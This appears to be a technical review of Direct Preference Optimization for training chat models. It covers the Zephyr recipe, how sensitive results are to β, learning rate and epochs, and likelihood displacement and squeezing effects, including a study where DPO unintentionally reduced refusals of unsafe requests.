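Tunstall and colleagues wanted to train a small chat model without human labels. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the filtered UltraChat dialogues for one epoch, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs. The DPO stage used β = 0.1, batches of 32 pairs and a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, half the rate in the original DPO paper. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

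The finished model scored well on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which both use GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures measure how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Size | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
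| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

These scores are now dated, but they explain why DPO spread so quickly. After a few hours of training, a 7-billion-parameter model beat an RLHF model ten times its size on MT-Bench. Zephyr remained much weaker than the proprietary models in math and coding. It solved only 12.7% of the school math problems in GSM8K, according to its official description, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*.

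The table does not isolate the effect of DPO. Xwin-LM, the closest PPO rival, started from Llama 2 and used different data, so its lower scores may have nothing to do with PPO. GPT-4 also labeled Zephyr's preference pairs before it graded the model's answers. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor models trained on its own judgments, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

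The Zephyr paper also reports that DPO improved performance on academic tests, but its evidence is a comparison of Zephyr with other groups' models rather than with Zephyr's own SFT version. One of the four tests was TruthfulQA, whose questions appear among UltraFeedback's prompts.

### What each stage contributed

Tunstall and colleagues ran a better test of DPO, training Mistral 7B in four ways with one epoch for each stage.

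| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, DPO failed badly. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot learn from feedback at all, but their sample output suggests a narrower failure to learn the chat format. Asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, the model correctly answered second, then repeatedly printed the markers that separate turns in a conversation. DPO apparently teaches this format poorly, while SFT teaches it well.

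PPO can have a similar weakness. When Havrilla and colleagues skipped SFT, PPO worked only for their two largest models, with about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Neither method replaces SFT, so the quality of a DPO model depends partly on the data and settings used for SFT.

Fine-tuning the SFT model on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered its scores on both tests. DPO on the same dataset raised its MT-Bench score by 0.36 points, so the comparison with a rejected response evidently mattered. In the Reddit experiment, too, further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries had brought little improvement.

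Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO's gain as large on both tests, but most of the gain on AlpacaEval came after the first epoch. One epoch raised the win rate by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for each score. The final model reached 90.6% after three epochs, so the number of epochs was worth tuning.

### Overfitting without a visible cost

The policy had begun to memorize its training pairs by the end of the first epoch, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect in later epochs. The training log published by Hugging Face shows the effect on held-out pairs, which the policy had not trained on.

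| Point in training | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out margin | Held-out log-probability, chosen | Held-out log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.23 | −254 | −259 |
| Near the end of epoch 1 | 0.497 | 0.529 | 1.42 | −260 | −277 |
| Near the end of epoch 2 | 0.135 | 0.602 | 2.38 | −273 | −299 |
| Near the end of epoch 3 | 0.005 | 0.752 | 3.79 | −299 | −340 |

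The training loss dropped from about 0.5 to 0.09 almost as soon as training began a second pass through the same pairs. The held-out loss was lowest at step 400, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. By the end of training it had risen to 0.752, worse than the 0.693 before training.

Held-out accuracy nevertheless stayed near 80%. The two results are compatible because the loss depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. A pair that the policy misranks by a margin of 4 adds 4.02 to the total loss, so a minority of such pairs can outweigh many correct ones. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/64, so each probably comes from only 64 pairs, which would give a standard error of about five percentage points.

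Overfitting did not harm the chat scores. The best model was trained with DPO for three epochs, although its held-out loss had by then risen far above its lowest point. The usual rule of stopping when held-out loss starts to rise would have ended the run after about 400 of its 5,800 steps, so the loss was a poor guide to when to stop training in this case.

The length of the SFT stage also mattered. When Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse instead of better. The effect was small, with MT-Bench scores ranging only from about 7.0 to 7.3 across all combinations of one to three epochs for each stage. But it means that users can't choose the best length for DPO independently of the length of SFT.

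### How far the experiments tested the original claim

The strongest evidence that DPO is easy to tune is that the settings changed little between experiments. Two teams, one using HH-RLHF and the other UltraFeedback, chose the same β and learning rates that differed by a factor of two, even though their models and types of labels were different. Summarization was the exception, with a β five times as high. The suggested starting range for β in the published code is 0.1 to 0.5, so users still have to search for a value within it.

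However, successful runs are a selective sample. Zephyr-β was the second model in its series. The first, Zephyr-α, was also trained with DPO but scored 6.88 on MT-Bench, 0.46 points lower. Neither paper reports how many attempts failed before the published ones.

Neither study reported results for different learning rates, so neither shows how much a poor choice would reduce quality. Only the movie-review experiment varied β, and it measured the trade-off between reward and divergence, not chatbot quality. Zephyr's sensitivity to the number of training epochs is the only direct measurement in either paper of how difficult a chat model is to tune.

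There is less evidence on stability. Quality held up during training on HH-RLHF and over three epochs on UltraFeedback, but that is only one of the three measures. Neither paper gives the other two, the share of DPO runs that collapsed and the variation between random seeds, and the published log for Zephyr covers a single seed.

DPO achieved better final quality than PPO in the two tasks where they were compared directly, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. Its lead in summarization was modest and came from a comparison with one PPO setup. Later studies would need to test whether that lead held against carefully tuned PPO.

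## How much tuning does offline DPO need?

After the first DPO papers, researchers began to measure how much quality depends on settings, mainly β and the learning rate. Most successful full fine-tuning runs used a very low learning rate, while the best β varied by dataset.

### The learning rate

DPO needs only small changes to the policy, so it works with a low learning rate. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses in a pair have 250 tokens. To reach a margin of 1, the gap between their log-probabilities must grow by 10. Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected one's by 5 achieves this, and changes each token's probability by only about 2% on average. If the learning rate is too low, the policy barely differs from the SFT model after training on all the pairs, and the loss is still close to its starting value of 0.693. If the learning rate is too high, the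 updates overshoot and can damage abilities that the pairs do not cover.

By Lambert's account, people mostly tried to carry recipes over from PPO until about autumn 2023, when they found data and settings that worked. Late that year, he wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that he thought a large part of the advance came from simply lowering the learning rate. Zephyr and Tülu 2 used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while many practitioners defaulted to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times as high. Lambert also suspected that something about UltraFeedback helped. The low learning rate and the new dataset arrived together, so Zephyr's success does not show how much each contributed.

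The Tülu 2 team copied Zephyr's settings for a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Zephyr, and the first run succeeded. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, wrote that this had never happened before in his career. The settings also transferred between model families, from Mistral to Llama 2. But both teams trained on UltraFeedback, so the run did not test whether the settings suit other preference pairs.

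In *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching, two members of the Zephyr team, later recommended a DPO learning rate about 100 times lower than for SFT. Zephyr's DPO rate was 40 times lower than its peak SFT rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Thinking Machines suggests 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for DPO, which is 2 to 20 times Zephyr's rate. Someone who starts from published advice still has to search a more than tenfold range of learning rates.

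### How the best β depends on the pairs

If β is too high, the trained model stays close to the SFT model, and if it is too low, the model can drift away and fit accidental patterns in the dataset.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how the right value of β depends on the data in *β-DPO*. They trained small Pythia models on HH-RLHF for one epoch in batches of 64. They also built a second dataset that kept the prompts and chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model, which made the two responses differ more. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the resulting win rates.

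| Preference pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HH-RLHF | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Rejected responses from Pythia | 7% | 28% | 31% |

The best β for HH-RLHF, 0.1, was the worst for the second dataset, where it scored 24 points below the best value. A β of 0.3 scored six points below the best value on HH-RLHF and three points below it on the second dataset, so an intermediate β was the safer choice for unfamiliar data.

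The weight in the DPO gradient helps explain the reversal. Suppose the policy has already widened the log-probability gap of an easy pair by 20. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the pair still has a weight of 0.12, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. With β = 0.5, the margin is 10 and the weight is almost zero. Fan and colleagues describe this as a filter that removes pairs the policy already separates well. HH-RLHF contains many pairs of similar quality and many contradictory labels, which limit how large the margins can grow. A low β then lets the policy change noticeably despite the small margins.

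The size of the quality difference may not be the whole explanation. In the second dataset, the chosen and rejected responses also come from different models, so the policy can tell them apart by style. The rejected ones resemble what the policy would write, so lowering their probability may push it away from its normal output.

These results also conflict with a common rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a β of 0.1 by default, 0.2 for noisy data, 0.5 for safety training that must not harm other abilities, and 0.01 only for extremely clean data. But the lowest β that Wu and colleagues tabulated worked best on HH-RLHF, whose labels are notoriously noisy, and the highest worked best on the second dataset, where the chosen response was probably better in most pairs. The guide gives no measurements to support its values.

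DPO was much less sensitive to β in the HH-RLHF sweep by Xu and colleagues, where a poor choice reduced its gain over SFT by at most about 18%, compared with almost half for PPO. This is the most direct evidence that β can be tuned less carefully in DPO than in PPO. But the sweep covered a narrow range, up to 0.2, and the losses Wu and colleagues found were at 0.3 and 0.5.

### Wider searches for β

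Hugging Face ran one of the widest β sweeps in 2024. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes 60 runs at a fixed learning rate, covering ten β values for DPO and two related losses, IPO and KTO, on two 7-billion-parameter models. Zephyr's SFT model was tuned with UltraFeedback pairs, and OpenHermes-2.5 with pairs based on the OpenOrca dataset. The β values were 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.01, which the team added because such a small value had been effective in some configurations. Tunstall and Beeching recommend trying a slightly wider range, from 0.01 to 1.0.

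Even the best-known recipe's β is uncertain. The Zephyr paper gives β = 0.1, but a reply in a forum thread, eengad's *Question*, links to a configuration file in Hugging Face's recipe collection that sets it to 0.01. The reply is weak evidence about how the published model was trained, but it suggests that two people who both followed "the Zephyr recipe" could have used values a factor of ten apart.

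Several researchers have tried to remove the search altogether. Wu and colleagues adjust β for every batch according to the formula

β = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

where β₀ is the usual value, M is the average margin in the batch and M₀ is a running average over earlier batches. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.15. The method also filters out pairs with extreme margins. Setting β separately for each pair made training unstable, so they kept it constant within a batch. They report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The user still has to choose β₀, however, and α is a new setting.

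### β, epochs and the wrong yardstick

A low β lets the policy move further from the reference model, and more epochs give it more time to do so. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, tracked this over five epochs. They trained four models on about 73,000 pairs, most of them from UltraFeedback, and compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from, so a win rate below 50% means that DPO made the model worse. Two language models judged the answers, and the scores correct for the judges' preference for long answers.

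The hyperparameter search first covered six learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ with β = 0.1, then four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 at the best learning rate. The runs on the two Llama models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

| Model | Parameters trained | Selected learning rate | Best win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | All | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.3% |
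| SmolLM2, 360 million | All | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 51.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | 64.5% |

With β = 0.01, the 360-million-parameter model reached 71.8% after one epoch but fell to 53.2% by the fifth. The 1-billion-parameter model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% at the same β. With β = 0.05, it reached about 51% late in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, β = 0.01 gave the best result.

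Najafi and Fyshe conclude that DPO is highly sensitive to β. Based on the table, the learning rate is another likely cause of the poor results. The two models with poor results were the only two trained at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the highest learning rate in the search and 1,000 times Zephyr's. Even the lowest rate they tried was twice Zephyr's. LoRA often tolerates higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, but the 135-million-parameter model did not use it.

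They had selected these settings by accuracy on held-out pairs. For all four models, β = 0.01, the lowest value available, scored best on this measure. Held-out accuracy takes little compute because it needs no new responses, but it doesn't measure the quality of what the policy writes. At 1 billion parameters, the win rate for the selected β then collapsed. Users who tune DPO this way can therefore end up with a bad model even after a careful search.

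In the study, the best stopping point depended on the goal. Najafi and Fyshe also tested the models on ten question-answering benchmarks. The 1-billion-parameter checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy (47.7%) had a win rate of 46.6%, while the one with the best win rate (51.5%) had an accuracy of 43.7%.

Tülu 2 trained more smoothly. According to Interconnects, its AlpacaEval win rate rose by five points in the first epoch, four in the second and only marginally in the third. The team chose the third-epoch model based mostly on impression. Lambert also doubted that Zephyr's results really differed between numbers of epochs, because such small differences on MT-Bench are often within the noise. Training for one, two or three epochs may therefore make little difference at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but at much higher rates an extra epoch can ruin the model.

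### Batch size and smaller choices

A larger batch averages over more pairs, so a few wrong labels have less influence on each update, but it also reduces the number of updates per epoch. With 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Zephyr's batch size of 32 gives about 1,900 updates per epoch, and the 128 used by Najafi and Fyshe gives about 480. Making as many updates with the larger batch takes four epochs instead of one, so the policy trains on every pair four times and has more opportunity to memorize it. Tunstall and Beeching describe batch size as a trade-off with the number of epochs.

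Published DPO runs have used batches of 32, 64 and 128 with good results, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of batch size. Batch size could matter less in DPO than in PPO because every DPO pair provides a training signal. With PPO, Xu and colleagues needed large batches to beat the SFT model on code.

Tunstall and Beeching also found that the Adam optimizer appeared to work better than RMSProp, that a cosine learning-rate schedule worked better than a linear one, and that LoRA seemed to keep the policy from overfitting. Zephyr used a linear schedule, so the cosine schedule is evidently not essential.

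### Length normalization and the missing reference model

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the standard DPO loss gives long responses more influence. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, and training changes every token's log-probability by 0.02 in the desired direction. The chosen response's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 8, so the rejected response supplies four-fifths of the increase in the margin. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens, which makes the two contributions equal.

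*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that standard DPO consistently produced long, lower-quality responses, and that length-normalized DPO produced more concise ones with no loss of quality. Normalization adds no new setting, but it changes the scale of β. For 250-token responses, a normalized β of 25 has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.1. Keeping the old β after switching to the normalized loss would therefore constrain the policy far too weakly.

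SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, normalizes for length and also saves memory by dropping the reference model. It calculates the reward from the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a target margin γ. The user has to tune γ and β together. Fan and colleagues varied γ on the two kinds of pairs that Wu and colleagues had used, with β = 2 for the original pairs and β = 10 for those with larger differences.

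| Preference pairs | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large differences | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

On pairs with small differences, a γ of 6 ruined the model, while on the other pairs γ hardly mattered. Fan and colleagues' method, ξ-DPO, replaces β and γ with a single target that the user sets from the data before training. They recommend the 90th to 95th percentile of the initial reward gaps for pairs with small differences and the 97th to 99.9th for pairs with large differences, so the user still has to know which kind of dataset they have.

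The studies that find DPO most sensitive to β mostly propose a replacement for it, so the researchers had less reason to tune DPO well than to tune their own method. The quality of the baseline can determine which method wins. Najafi and Fyshe report that Meng and colleagues found well-tuned DPO better than many later alternatives. In Najafi and Fyshe's own experiments, DPO also beat SimPO every time. The SimPO paper found the opposite, but they note that its experiments used larger models and trained all the parameters.

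### The starting model

DPO normally uses the SFT model as both its starting point and its reference. Thinking Machines advises that this model should already write in the style of the preference data, after a light SFT stage if necessary. Tunstall and Beeching add that the best SFT model does not become the best DPO model. A team therefore cannot settle on an SFT model before tuning DPO, so it has to search over more than the DPO settings.

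An audio experiment shows how much the starting model can matter. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates that set an equalizer. They compared offline DPO with GRPO, the online method without a value model, at four values of β. The table gives the share of answers in the required format on a type of request absent from training.

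| β | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO gives a malformed answer the lowest possible reward as soon as the policy produces one, while DPO can correct only the errors that appear in its stored pairs. A low β lets the policy drift, so it may make new errors that those pairs don't cover.

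The first row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Setting β = 0 in GRPO only removes the KL penalty, but in DPO it multiplies every margin by zero, so the loss is constant and the policy learns nothing. The 0% may just be the untrained model's result on the short instructions used in these runs. The larger model's results also rise from 0% to 69% and then fall to 10%, which a simple account of drift does not predict.

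The DPO runs started from a general chat model that had not yet learned the format. SFT on good coordinates alone brought the larger model to 100%. When Stylianou and colleagues ran DPO at β = 1.0 after GRPO, the larger model kept the format in 100% of answers in four of five configurations and 78% in the fifth. The pairs also differed, but the jump from 10% suggests that the starting model mattered more than β. Zephyr had a similar problem when its developers skipped SFT.

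Those five configurations also illustrate Tunstall and Beeching's warning. They differed in how many answers GRPO sampled per request. The five GRPO models scored almost the same, from 0.50 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is the setting listeners liked best, but after DPO with the same β, the scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.60. Four runs of the best configuration with different seeds averaged 0.58, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

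The task is far from ordinary chat, since a reply is useless unless it is a valid pair of coordinates. The models are also small. The experiment is therefore more of a warning for uses that need an exact format, such as structured data or commands, than for chatbots.

### An equal search for every algorithm

A fair comparison of tuning needs the same search budget for each method. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with more than 3,500 training runs on about 16 algorithms. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, with two kinds of reward for the summaries. For each algorithm, they searched a grid of three learning rates (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵), three KL penalty weights (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm. They chose these grids after consulting the algorithms'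 developers.

DPO ranked near the top, along with IPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO and a method that imitates the best of several samples. Its best learning rate was 10⁻⁷ in all three set-ups, while its best KL weight was 0.05 in one and 0.3 in the other two. As in the offline studies, the best learning rate carried over between set-ups more reliably than the best KL weight.

Like DPO, other algorithms also worked best with small steps. On HH-RLHF, 12 of the 15 algorithms in the published list of best settings, including PPO, did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. This was the lowest value in the grid, so even lower ones might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues suggest that either small updates or a strong KL penalty can restrain the policy, but that using both may hold it back too much.

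They still call careful tuning essential, because poor settings led to collapse into repetitive output or to overly conservative updates. Their evidence applies only indirectly to offline DPO, because their online version collected new preferences during training and could correct errors that would persist with a fixed dataset. The ranking is also approximate, because the win rates come from 200 prompts judged by a larger Gemma model with an estimated accuracy of 70%.

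### DPO in recent model recipes

Developers of open models kept using DPO after 2023 but changed its data, its loss and its place in training. Lambert describes several of these recipes.

| Model | Loss | Preference data | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (2023) | DPO | UltraFeedback | After SFT |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO | A larger synthetic set, partly with the model's own responses | After SFT |
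| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | DPO | Reasoning traces | After SFT |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | DPO | Reasoning traces, with chosen responses from a much stronger model than the rejected ones | After SFT |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Length-normalized DPO | Semi-online | Before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | DPO combined with Binary Classifier Optimization | Responses scored by a reward model that writes out its judgments | A single offline stage |

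Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Binary Classifier Optimization, the other half of Nemotron 3's loss, learns from responses individually labeled good or bad. LFM2's final stage rewards answers that a program can check.

Olmo 3's preference pairs follow delta learning, the idea that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. For example, a pair may have a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Such pairs resemble Wu and colleagues' second dataset, on which β = 0.1 gave by far the worst result. Wu and colleagues used small Pythia models, so the result may not hold for Olmo 3, but it is a good reason not to copy Zephyr's β for this kind of data.

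Lambert thinks that DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw their training data from many teacher models, and may add less in cleaner recipes. He thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He also considers the choice among DPO and its variants far less important than the base model and the data. If so, a team with a limited budget would gain more from comparing datasets than from comparing losses, although each new dataset may need its own β.

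### Do defaults transfer, and how large is the search?

The published values for the standard loss differ far more in the learning rate than in β.

| Source | Model size | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Up to 6 billion | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries |
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 | 7 and 70 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Thinking Machines, advice | Not specified | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 to start |
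| Najafi and Fyshe, selected by accuracy | 135 million to 8 billion | 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |

Researchers often use β = 0.1 partly because earlier users did. Those who varied β found better values both above and below 0.1, including 0.5 for the pairs with Pythia's responses and 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The wide spread in learning rates comes mostly from Najafi and Fyshe's unusual selection method and from LoRA. For full fine-tuning of models with billions of parameters, 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ is a well-supported starting range.

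A small search is therefore enough to tune offline DPO. Najafi and Fyshe needed ten runs per model, six for the learning rate and four for β, and a full grid of the same values would take 24. PPO adds at least five settings, such as the clipping range and λ. With three values per setting, DPO's four main settings give 81 combinations, and adding PPO's five gives 19,683. That is too many to try, so PPO users take most of their settings from earlier projects, as DPO users do with β.

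DPO runs are also shorter. Ivison and colleagues reported that PPO took roughly nine times as long to train, so ten DPO runs take only slightly longer than one PPO run. To choose the best of the resulting models, the user also has to generate and judge answers from each, because the model with the highest held-out accuracy may not be the best.

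## How can the DPO loss fall while the model gets worse?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two stored responses. Many different policies produce the same margin, and some generate much worse answers than others.

In the worked example, training moved the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from −50 and −48 to −49 and −52. If they had fallen to −55 and −58 instead, the loss would still be 0.474, but the chosen response would have only about 1/150 of its original probability. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses would have to gain what this pair lost, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

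The same pattern occurs in real runs. During Zephyr's training, held-out chosen responses became less likely while the margin grew. Zephyr was still a good chat model, so this drop in likelihood alone does not prove that the model got worse.

### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

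Earlier work attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training pairs. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

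| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | None listed |

The fall in the last row is the largest, but it is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". In the other three rows, the two responses mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning.

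The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, or vector, called the hidden embedding. It also has a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

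Suppose the vectors had just two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is, with No at (2, 1), Never at (3, 0) and Yes at (−2, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 1), or less negative and more common. Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the scores by −1 for No, −3 for Never and +3 for Yes. The margin of No over Never grows, as DPO requires, but Yes gains the most. If No, Never and Yes started with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, they would end at about 23%, 1% and 77%. Real models have thousands of coordinates and training also adjusts the token vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens whose vectors align best with this difference gain the most.

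For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in a response. The score is then

⟨S(chosen), S(rejected)⟩ − ‖S(chosen)‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second is a squared length. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, while in low-scoring groups they gained. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

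### How safety training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then applied DPO to a practical task, teaching chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The starting models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

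DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result because the training data contained only unsafe requests, and unfamiliar data cannot explain it because the models had written the responses themselves.

Filtering the dataset was the most effective remedy. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both complied. Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset and no training, but a team that discards 85% of its pairs needs a large dataset.

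This experiment is close to a worst case, since most of its pairs contrasted two acceptable refusals. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

### Very unlikely rejected responses

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different mechanism, the squeezing effect. This effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when another model wrote it.

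Lowering one token's log-probability raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The last token lost less than one percentage point, but the top token gained about ten, mostly from the middle two. Pushing down the top token instead would have lowered it to about 60% and raised the other three.

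DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. For one-token responses, this exactly cancels the squeezing, because the chosen and rejected tokens share the same probability distribution. In longer responses, the tokens after the first difference are predicted from different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both became less likely. But the log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. They suggest that this concentration of probability on a few tokens may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. Most DPO runs last one to three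 epochs, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use.

The proposed remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely enough that DPO can lower their probability without also lowering that of other responses. Judges compared the resulting models with ones that had the usual SFT stage.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
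|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, although the two judges disagreed about how much.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest along sharply curved directions of the loss surface when training lowers a response's probability, and proposes an optimizer that favors flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images and text, and links it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model.

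These results complicate the advice to use clearly different responses. Pairs that are too similar can cause displacement, but a rejected response that the policy would almost never write can cause squeezing.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

Another group of remedies changes the loss. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is βλ times the fall in log-probability, where λ is a new setting. In the worked example, the policy with log-probabilities of −49 and −52 incurs no penalty. At −55 and −58, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. This cancels the margin and returns the loss to 0.693.

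A more common approach adds an SFT term:

DPO loss − α · log π(chosen | x)

The new term directly rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) shows that adding it corresponds to optimizing the margin while keeping the chosen responses' average log-probability above a minimum. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, users of Hugging Face's trainer can add the term by listing two losses and their weights.

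The evidence that the SFT term helps is strongest in mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on its own correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. Under plain DPO, the correct solutions became less likely, especially when the model had first been trained to imitate them. Adding the SFT term prevented this drop and improved test accuracy. The full method raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%, but it also generated new solutions in several rounds, so only part of that gain comes from the term.

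Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals on the refusal task but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The term makes the chosen refusal more likely, but it doesn't remove the confusing comparison between two refusals.

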